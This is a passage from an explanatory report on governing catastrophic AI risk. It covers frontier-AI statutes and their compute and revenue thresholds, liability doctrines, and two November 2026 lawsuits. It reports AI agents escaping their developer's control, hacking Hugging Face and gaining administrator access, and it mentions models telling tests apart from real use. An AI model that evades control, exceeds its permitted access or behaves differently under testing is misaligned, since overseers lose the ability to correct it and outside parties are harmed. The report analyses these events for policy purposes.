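| **What companies said** | Many publicly doubted the science | Denied the harm for over 40 years | Disputed the science, then accepted it | Several warned of catastrophe and kept building |
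| **Main benefits** | Most of the world's energy | Enjoyment for smokers | Cooling and insulation | Software, research and perhaps new medicines |
| **Substitutes** | Increasingly available | Other nicotine products, or quitting | Available within years | None with the same range of abilities |
| **Military value** | High | Low | Low, except for related firefighting gases | High |

The most important difference between these cases and AI is that the feared AI catastrophe has not happened. Heede could measure each company's contribution by counting barrels, but AI danger has no comparable unit. Computing power can be measured, but if companies were charged by how much they used, one with good safeguards would owe as much as one with none that used the same amount.

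Callahan and Mankin's method therefore cannot yet work for AI, but Heede's experience is still useful. Researchers had to reconstruct 150 years of oil and coal production from documents in libraries, and many early records no longer existed. Governments could now require AI companies to keep records of training runs, safety tests and incidents, while they are easy to collect. Investigators would then have a much better chance of finding out who contributed to any disaster.

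Unlike the tobacco companies, Anthropic and OpenAI have published warnings and many of their own failures, so the fraud case against the tobacco industry would not apply to their warnings about catastrophe. Anthropic also advertises its safety record, which the cigarette makers' pact would have forbidden. Low-tar cigarettes are the more relevant comparison for AI companies' safety claims. Smokers believed the tobacco companies' safety claims because they could not check them, and a claim that a model's safeguards work is just as hard for an ordinary customer to check.

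Openness about the danger also affects the date from which a company's responsibility should be counted. Climate lawyers disagree about whether to count emissions from 1850, 1977 or 1990 because oil companies sold fuel for decades before anyone understood the danger. OpenAI had no such period of ignorance, since Altman published his warning months before he co-founded the company.

Comparing everyone who doubts the danger of AI with the tobacco lobby would be unfair, because cigarette companies publicly denied what they privately accepted. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, disagree with the warnings openly and give reasons that anyone can examine. But AI's critics can fairly object to requiring proof of catastrophe before anyone acts, since with smoking the proof came from people who had already died of lung cancer.

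AI's benefits make the comparison with tobacco weaker still. A ban on advanced AI might delay treatments for serious diseases, whereas a ban on cigarettes would deprive smokers of some enjoyment. Oil is a closer comparison because it is useful and dangerous, and armed forces depend on it. The Montreal Protocol covered halons even though armies used these gases to put out fires in tanks and aircraft. Rich countries stopped making halons in 1994, and the US military kept a stockpile for essential uses. That solution would be less attractive for AI, because a stockpile of old models loses its value if a rival keeps building better ones.

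Despite these differences, the earlier cases still show that voluntary promises alone are unreliable. Tobacco companies used them cynically. AI companies may well have been sincere, but Anthropic and its rivals still weakened their promises to pause when competition made those promises harder to keep. DuPont kept its promise once a treaty restrained its competitors and it had a substitute to sell.

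Withdrawal would cost most frontier AI companies far more than it cost DuPont. Google could stop training frontier models and still have a huge advertising business, but OpenAI and Anthropic would lose most of their income. They are therefore less likely to stop on their own, whatever they believe about the danger. A limit on only the most dangerous kinds of training would cost them less, because they could keep selling their existing models.

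## How do laws decide which companies could cause a catastrophe?

Laws meant to cover only the most dangerous AI developers select companies by criteria such as the computing power used to train a model or the company's revenue, because nobody can yet measure how much risk a company adds. A company can therefore come under one of these laws without anyone showing that it has raised the risk of a catastrophe.

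### Who the laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and the European Union (EU) AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first of the state laws. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as milder than SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024.

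According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or starts training one intending to use that many. An operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any company that controls it or that it controls.

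New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two tests. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment switched the definition to revenue, which brought the law closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

| Law | Test | Harm that counts | Main duties | Start |
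|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; full duties only with revenue over $500 million | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours and file a statement of ownership | 1 January 2027 |
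| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; or designation by the European Commission | Significant effects on the EU market, health, safety, security, rights or society, with no figure | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

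The three states define catastrophic risk in the same words. The harm must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and falls in share prices.

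The EU's definition is wider and vaguer than the American ones. In the Act's wording, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread "at scale across the value chain". It includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A company that used AI to help a small group take lasting control of a country could fall under this definition, but would probably fall outside the American ones unless the model also committed a crime or escaped control.

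### What the laws require

In all three states, a large developer writes its own safety framework, and the law requires the developer to follow it. None of the laws defines how much risk is too much. A weak framework is easier to comply with than a demanding one, although the developer must publish its framework and give reasons for any major change.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a kind of registration. Large developers must tell an office in the state's Department of Financial Services who they are and, if they are privately held, who owns 5% or more of them. They also pay the office's costs. The office can write further reporting rules without new legislation, so New York's requirements could become stricter than those in the statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that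 the governor signed the final version in March 2026.

Illinois goes furthest. It is the only one of the three to require a yearly outside audit, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor can see documents that the company has redacted for the public. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the Act and its own framework, so a company whose models were extremely dangerous could still get a good report.

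Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules, and only a state's attorney general can seek the fines. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the other two states allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

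The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked another company in July 2026, nobody reported any injuries. California's law would have required OpenAI to report the escape only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state may therefore never learn of an incident that gives useful warning of a disaster, because the incident did too little damage.

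The EU's requirements concern the models more directly. Providers must evaluate their models, try to make them fail, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The EU also has stronger enforcement powers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to demand corrective measures, request the recall of a model in serious cases, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion in the EU, compared with up to $1 million for a violation in California.

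Enforcement has barely begun. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

The modest demands of California's SB 53 were partly deliberate. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says the law is meant to produce evidence for later rules, because lawmakers risk locking in policies that don't work if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

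### What the tests stand in for

Laws use computing power as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more. Developers also know roughly how much they will use before training starts. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, considering whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two, but outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a secretive company has used.

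The weakness is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. A common rule of thumb for the computing power used in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). These figures imply that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A month later DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, on several tests of mathematics and coding.

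Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in just over two years. A fixed threshold would then miss developers whose models had the same abilities that justified the threshold. The EU's lawmakers expected this, and the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the Commission must adjust the figure when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary. Adjusting it is difficult because a lower threshold continues to cover the same dangers but brings in more and more small developers, while a higher one limits the number of developers covered but no longer covers those dangers.

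Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance. It may also indicate how many people use the company's products, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. The test also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2027 to $5 billion in 2028 would not count as a large developer until January 2029. California's legislature acknowledged the gap, writing that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state might then need another law.

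Capability is the criterion closest to what lawmakers care about, but nobody can measure it until a model exists. By then, staff may be using the model internally, or someone may have stolen it. Tests can also miss capabilities, especially now that some models can distinguish tests from real use.

Another problem with the EU's version is that it compares models with each other. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Some models would therefore qualify even if every leading model were harmless, and a model that could help build a biological weapon might stop qualifying once other models became much more capable. The compute threshold limits this second problem as long as the Commission leaves it unchanged.

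The Commission can also designate models that the threshold misses, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the model's size and training data among the criteria. Others are its autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the model (the full set is at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Designation is more flexible than a numerical threshold but less predictable, and it depends on officials noticing the right model in time.

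### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some researchers think laws should regulate AI companies rather than individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research. They suggest a threshold such as $1 billion a year.

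They argue that much of the danger comes from what a company does rather than from the properties of one model. A company decides who can access its secrets, how it uses unreleased models and whether staff can raise concerns, and these decisions affect every model it builds. Models are also increasingly hard to tell apart, because developers keep retraining them and combine several in one product. A spending test would exempt universities and most start-ups, and it would not go out of date whenever someone found a cheaper way to train.

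The events of 2026 support part of this argument. OpenAI's agents escaped from inside the company, so a law that took effect only when a company released a model would have come too late. Several criteria for a catastrophic risk actor, such as conduct and accountability, also make sense only for an organisation, not for a model.

The objection to a spending test is that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever owns it. If a small company that spent only $50 million publishes the weights of a model that can design viruses, its low spending does not reduce the harm to victims. The test would be weakest in the situation people fear from cheaper methods, when hundreds of developers can afford abilities that once cost billions. Companies could also avoid the test by splitting up their research or paying a partner to do the training, although a rule that counts affiliates together would prevent the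 simplest versions of this.

Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different dangers. The risks from theft, internal use and racing depend on the company, while the risk of misuse of an open model depends mainly on the model. The state laws combine the two approaches, using computing power to decide which developers are covered and revenue to decide how much they have to do. This leaves gaps, because the full duties apply only to developers that meet both criteria.

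### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies offer general-purpose models in all three states and in the EU. Company A is a retailer that has built its own chatbot. Company B is a start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors. Company C is a small firm whose model answers ordinary questions but is exceptionally good at biology.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
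| Annual revenue | $80 billion | $40 million | $5 million |
| Operations used in training | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Ability | Two years behind the best models | Level with the best models | Level with the best at designing viruses, weaker elsewhere |
| California, New York and Illinois | No duties | Basic duties, with no framework, audit or fines | No duties |
| EU | Full duties, unless it can show that its model poses no systemic risk | Full duties | No systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates its model |

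None of the American states would require any of the three companies to publish a safety framework. Company A has 160 times the revenue needed to count as a large developer but uses too little computing power. Company B uses three times the threshold for computing power, but its revenue is too low. EU law covers both because it has no revenue test and its computing threshold is a tenth as high.

The EU's result for Company A looks excessive, since better models have been able to do everything its chatbot can do for two years. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test, but may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The provider must supply the evidence for this, and if the evidence is too weak, the duties apply.

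Company C may be the most dangerous of the three, and no automatic test covers it. The EU's designation criteria mention models that work with biological sequences, so the Commission has a clear basis for acting, but it would first have to find out what the model could do.

These cases are deliberately hard to classify. Leading companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly meet every law's criteria, so for them the laws differ mostly in deadlines and fines. Differences in coverage matter more for developers just behind them. If open models trail the leaders by only a few months, a company like B or C could soon have models with the abilities that legislators had in mind when they wrote rules for the largest companies.

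### Sorting chemical sites by weight

European governments faced a similar problem with chemical plants. In July 1976, a plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, over nearby homes. The first Seveso Directive followed in 1982. The current version, from 2012, sorts sites by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold.

Most listed substances have two thresholds, which for chlorine are 10 and 25 tonnes. A site that reaches the lower one must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. A site that reaches the upper one must also produce a detailed safety report and an emergency plan, and inspectors normally visit it every year instead of every three years.

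A site can also qualify by holding smaller amounts of several substances. For each one, the operator divides the quantity on site (q) by the threshold (Q) and adds up the results for substances with the same type of hazard. The rules apply if:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below the lower-tier thresholds of 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia. The lower-tier rules still apply, because the site's fractions of each threshold are added together and 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, which is more than 1. The AI laws have no similar rule for adding up a company's models. A company that trained five separate models with 8 × 10²⁵ operations each would use four times California's threshold in total but would not count as a frontier developer.

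Like a compute threshold, Seveso's test is based on the harm a site could cause, regardless of its safety record. A careful operator with 30 tonnes of chlorine has the same duties as a careless one, and uses its safety report to show the precautions it takes. Being covered by the law therefore doesn't imply that an operator has done anything wrong.

But weight is a much better measure of danger than computing power. Inspectors can check how much chlorine a tank holds, and a tonne of it is as poisonous now as it was in 1982, whereas the same number of operations produces a more capable model almost every year.

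Even so, the EU has had to correct its thresholds after disasters. In 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at a factory in Toulouse and killed about 30 people. The site was already subject to the strictest rules, but those rules did not adequately address the reject material that exploded. Two years later the EU gave such material its own category.

### MetLife and the burden of proof

American financial regulators have tried judging companies one at a time. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can designate a company that isn't a bank for supervision by the Federal Reserve, under stricter rules, if serious financial trouble at the company could threaten the stability of the financial system.

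The Council designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and, in December 2014, the insurer MetLife. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down its designation, mainly for two reasons.

One concerned the likelihood that MetLife would get into financial trouble. In guidance from 2012, the Council had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to such trouble, but it assumed that MetLife was already in trouble and looked only at what would happen next. Collyer ruled that the Council had changed its approach without admitting it or explaining why. She also found that it had not properly estimated the losses that MetLife's collapse would cause to other firms.

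The other reason was that the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, which argued that the expense could itself weaken the company. Collyer applied the reasoning of *Michigan v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" must normally give some attention to cost.

Whether a company is worth supervising depends on how likely it is to collapse, as well as how much damage its collapse would do. Suppose a collapse would do $500 billion of damage, and supervision costing $200 million a year would prevent it. If the chance of collapse is 2% a year, supervision saves an expected $10 billion a year, which is 50 times its cost. If the chance is 0.01% a year, it saves an expected $50 million, which is a quarter of its cost.

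The Council also had a serious argument. Regulators are bad at predicting which companies will fail, so a regulator that must show a disaster is likely before it can act will usually act too late. AIG, for example, looked sound to most people not long before its rescue in 2008. In 2019 the Council adopted guidance that required it to assess both likelihood and costs, but it dropped both requirements in 2023.

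An American agency that tried to designate AI companies individually would face a worse version of the same difficulty. Banks and insurers have failed many times, so the Council could have used historical data to estimate MetLife's chance of failure. No such data exist for AI catastrophes, so the agency would probably lose if a court demanded a well-supported probability.

Designation is still possible after the ruling. It came from a trial court, and the government dropped its appeal in 2018, so no higher court decided whether Collyer was right. Her point about likelihood also depended on the Council's own guidance. Congress could avoid much of the problem by stating in the law whether an agency must estimate the probability of disaster and how it should weigh the costs.

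Legislatures can also write the test into the statute, as California, New York and Illinois did. The attorney general then has to prove only that a company passed 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, not that it is likely to cause a disaster. The EU similarly presumes that a model above its threshold is risky unless the provider proves otherwise.

A drawback of California's fixed test is that an AI company can't leave the "large frontier developer" category by becoming safer, even if it spends billions of dollars on safeguards. The financial rules avoided this problem by letting the Council remove a designation when a company's risk fell. The Council did this for GE Capital in June 2016, after the company had sold most of its business, because its failure would no longer threaten the financial system.

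## Can a court hold a company liable for creating the risk?

Laws like California's SB 53 impose duties before anything goes wrong. Tort law, which covers wrongs outside a contract, usually applies after someone has suffered harm, when a court decides who should pay. No American court has yet decided whether an AI company is liable for making a catastrophe more likely, but two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 raise versions of the question.

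### Four legal routes

| Route | What the plaintiff must show | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed others a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused harm | Compensation |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused harm, however careful the company was | Compensation |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, such as health or safety | An end to the nuisance, and sometimes money to clean it up |
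| California's unfair competition law | A business practice is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | An end to the practice, return of money, and penalties if a public official sues |

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula. A company is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

B < P × L

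Suppose $2 million would pay for a better-isolated test network and remove a 1% chance of a hack that costs other people $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so a company that skips the precaution is negligent. The company could not defend itself by showing that its rivals skipped it too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for two lost barges because the tugs had no working radios, even though most tug operators didn't supply them.

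Negligence law works well when a company missed an obvious precaution, but less well when no known precaution would have worked. Courts will ask whether a company should have run another test, but seldom whether it should have trained the model at all.

Public nuisance law began with problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, and American courts disagree about how far it extends to products. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes even though they knew it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of legal products.

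California's unfair competition law lets plaintiffs base claims on violations of other laws, since any illegal business practice can count as unfair competition. Plaintiffs can't win damages under it, so it is better suited to stopping a company's conduct than to compensating victims.

### Is building frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

A builder who blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for a neighbour's cracked walls even if the crew did everything right. The rule comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It doesn't bind courts, but many follow it. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

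1. There is a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings.
2. The harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
4. The activity is not a matter of common usage.
5. The activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens.
6. Its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The judge weighs the factors, and an activity can qualify without meeting all six.

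To show the degree of risk, a plaintiff could cite the expert panel that put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at about 20% by late 2030. The company would reply that such figures are only beliefs, and that it has trained many models without injuring anyone. The Restatement's commentary helps the plaintiff with its example of a nuclear explosion, where the possible harm is so great that even a fairly small chance can be enough.

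The size of the harm also seems to favour the plaintiff, but that depends on which harm the judge considers. An AI failure could at worst cause human extinction, though the usual result so far has been something like a hacked server or a false tip to the police.

The third factor is probably the most contested. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped it strictly liable, because careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. AI companies could make the same argument about a badly isolated test. But Anthropic has told investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline, which suggests some of the danger would remain however careful the company was.

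Whether AI is in common usage depends on how the judge defines the activity. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), California's Supreme Court held a pest controller strictly liable after poison gas seeped into a shop and made an employee ill. Fumigation was a familiar service, but few people carried it out. By that reasoning, training frontier models is uncommon because only a handful of companies do it, even though millions of people use chatbots.

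The fifth factor, location, fits AI badly. Blasting is safer in a desert than in a city, but a data centre's location hardly matters if the danger can spread over the internet. A plaintiff could argue that a network connected to the internet is the wrong place to test hacking agents, just as a city is the wrong place to store explosives. The company would answer that an industrial park is the right place for a data centre. The Institute's newer summary, the Restatement (Third), drops this factor.

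The companies' best argument is AI's value to the community, since their models write software and may help cure diseases. The plaintiff could reply that the court should weigh only the extra value of the next model, because people could keep using the existing ones. Strict liability also doesn't ban an activity. If a model is worth more than the harm it does, the company can pay for the harm and still profit.

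A judge applying these factors could reasonably decide for or against strict liability for training a model. The case for it is weaker for release, because much of the harm would come from what customers do with the model. Courts have generally refused to treat selling guns as abnormally dangerous for the same reason. Publishing a model's weights might be an exception, since the developer gives up any chance to monitor the model's use or withdraw it.

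### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies' conduct is also a public nuisance.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two concern development, namely recursive self-improvement and building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

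Much of the complaint consists of the defendants' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". They also quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". They cite a Google DeepMind paper that says human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs accept these warnings, writing that the defendants "are not wrong".

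Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's statements against it, and these quotations are strong evidence that the companies knew about the danger, though much weaker evidence of how large it is. Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" is one expert's personal judgement, and things could go that badly without mass deaths.

The quotations still make it awkward for the companies to argue that a catastrophe is too speculative for a court to consider, because the plaintiffs can read out what the companies' leaders have said. This is a bigger problem for Anthropic than for Meta. Anthropic's prospectus warned that a catastrophe might cost more than the insurance industry could cover, while Meta's chief executive has sounded less alarmed.

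According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the plaintiffs want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of filing. The order would also bar AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable AI.

Such an order would be hard to apply. If a new model were better at mathematics but worse at hacking, lawyers could argue for months about whether it was "more capable". The order would also bind only five American companies, so it would not stop DeepSeek or Alibaba.

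Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control failures persuasive but thinks the plaintiffs will have a much harder time justifying this injunction. In his view, they treat a company's incomplete understanding of its models as a lack of meaningful control over them. Engineers can't predict everything an aircraft will do, but regulators let it fly if the risk is kept low enough. The plaintiffs can answer that AI companies, unlike airlines, don't have decades of accident records to show that their controls work.

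The companies could also argue that a court shouldn't decide this. California's legislature studied catastrophic AI risk and chose safety frameworks and reporting in SB 53 rather than a freeze, and the state's courts are wary of using unfair competition law to overrule such choices. But SB 53 doesn't permit companies to run agents that hack other people's computers.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

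CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports on a separate lawsuit, which claims that the four AI companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. A company could therefore be sued both for racing and for agreeing with its rivals to slow down. If a judge ordered the slowdown, the companies would have a much stronger defence against the antitrust claim.

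### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, but most of it concerns what OpenAI has already done.

About 700 agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards while experimenting with its models, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

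OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It makes the conventional argument that a company ran a dangerous experiment carelessly and misled the public about its precautions, so a judge doesn't have to predict what AI will do in future. That argument would be less helpful in a case for strict liability, because it implies that reasonable care could have prevented the attack. The nonprofits take nearly the opposite position, writing that there is "no reliable method" to control these systems.

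Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the practices, end the nuisance, return money and give up any profits the practices produced. He also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. But a court might count misleading statements instead. In a 2022 case over pelvic mesh implants, Johnson & Johnson had misled patients and doctors so many times that a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million, at $1,250 per violation.

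An OpenAI spokesperson says California's suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has found (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In a fuller version of the statement, OpenAI says it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

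OpenAI's conduct isn't excused by the fact that Anthropic's models also hacked outside organisations, though OpenAI has a point about being singled out. The improvements since July may persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary, but they don't show that the earlier safeguards were adequate.

Press reports of the two filings mentioned no rulings. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so both cases were at an early stage at the start of December.

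Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI said after the request that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A company may change its behaviour long before a court rules against it, although the lawsuit may not have been the main reason in this case, because the July attack had already put OpenAI under pressure.

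### Who can sue, and for what?

Anyone who sues needs standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. A private plaintiff can use California's unfair competition law only after losing money or property, so fear of extinction isn't enough. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

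This argument has a reasonable chance in a state court. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation could sue because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. The work must have a purpose other than preparing the lawsuit. Private plaintiffs in a nuisance case must also show a special injury that differs from the public's, which may be harder for the nonprofits. The attorney general sues on behalf of the public, so neither requirement applies.

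Causation is easy to show when a company's own agents attack someone. It is harder to show when a criminal misuses a model, because the company can blame the criminal. Courts are less likely to accept that defense if the crime was foreseeable, and AI companies test their models for these kinds of misuse.

Victims usually have to show that the company more likely than not caused their injury. Suppose the chance of a biological attack is 1% without a certain model and 3% with it. If an attack happens and nobody knows whether the attacker used the model, the chance that it made the difference is:

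(3% − 1%) ÷ 3% = 67%

The victims would probably win, because the probability that the model caused the attack is more than half. If the model had raised the chance of an attack only from 1% to 1.5%, that probability would be 33%, and the victims would probably get nothing. A company could then be responsible for a third of all such attacks without ever paying damages.

California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many companies had made DES, a drug that caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it, and victims often couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills. The court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. This approach would be difficult to apply to AI because DES was much the same whoever made it, while one AI model may be far more dangerous than another.

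The most basic obstacle is that the catastrophe hasn't happened. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), people whose water contained toxic chemicals sued over their fear of cancer. California's Supreme Court said they normally had to show they would more likely than not develop cancer, although they could recover the cost of medical checks. Few experts would say an AI catastrophe is more likely than not.

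Courts can sometimes stop a danger before it causes harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site and remove the waste, after finding that a serious injury was highly probable. One of the judges, Howard Ryan, added that a lower probability should be enough if the possible harm is severe.

Ryan's approach would greatly help the nonprofits. If a court would stop an activity with a 60% chance of killing 10 people (6 expected deaths), it should be at least as concerned about a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million (1,000 expected deaths). But a plaintiff could abuse this approach to block almost any new technology by imagining a terrible enough outcome. A court would need some evidence of how the disaster would happen and that its probability wasn't negligible.

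### Losses nobody could pay

Even a plaintiff with a perfect case can collect only what the defendant and its insurers have. Economists call a defendant that can't pay "judgment-proof". Suppose a company worth $1 trillion causes a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, a little below the figures that US agencies use to assess safety rules, the loss is $10 trillion. The victims could recover at most about a tenth of it.

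The prospect of liability would also give the company too little reason to be careful. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and the company could prevent it by spending $30 billion. The precaution would save society an expected $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the precaution would save it an expected $10 billion, and a company that cared only about money wouldn't spend the $30 billion.

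Compulsory insurance would solve the problem only for losses up to what the whole insurance industry could pay. After an extinction, there would also be no victims left to bring a claim and no court to hear it.

### Weil's proposal

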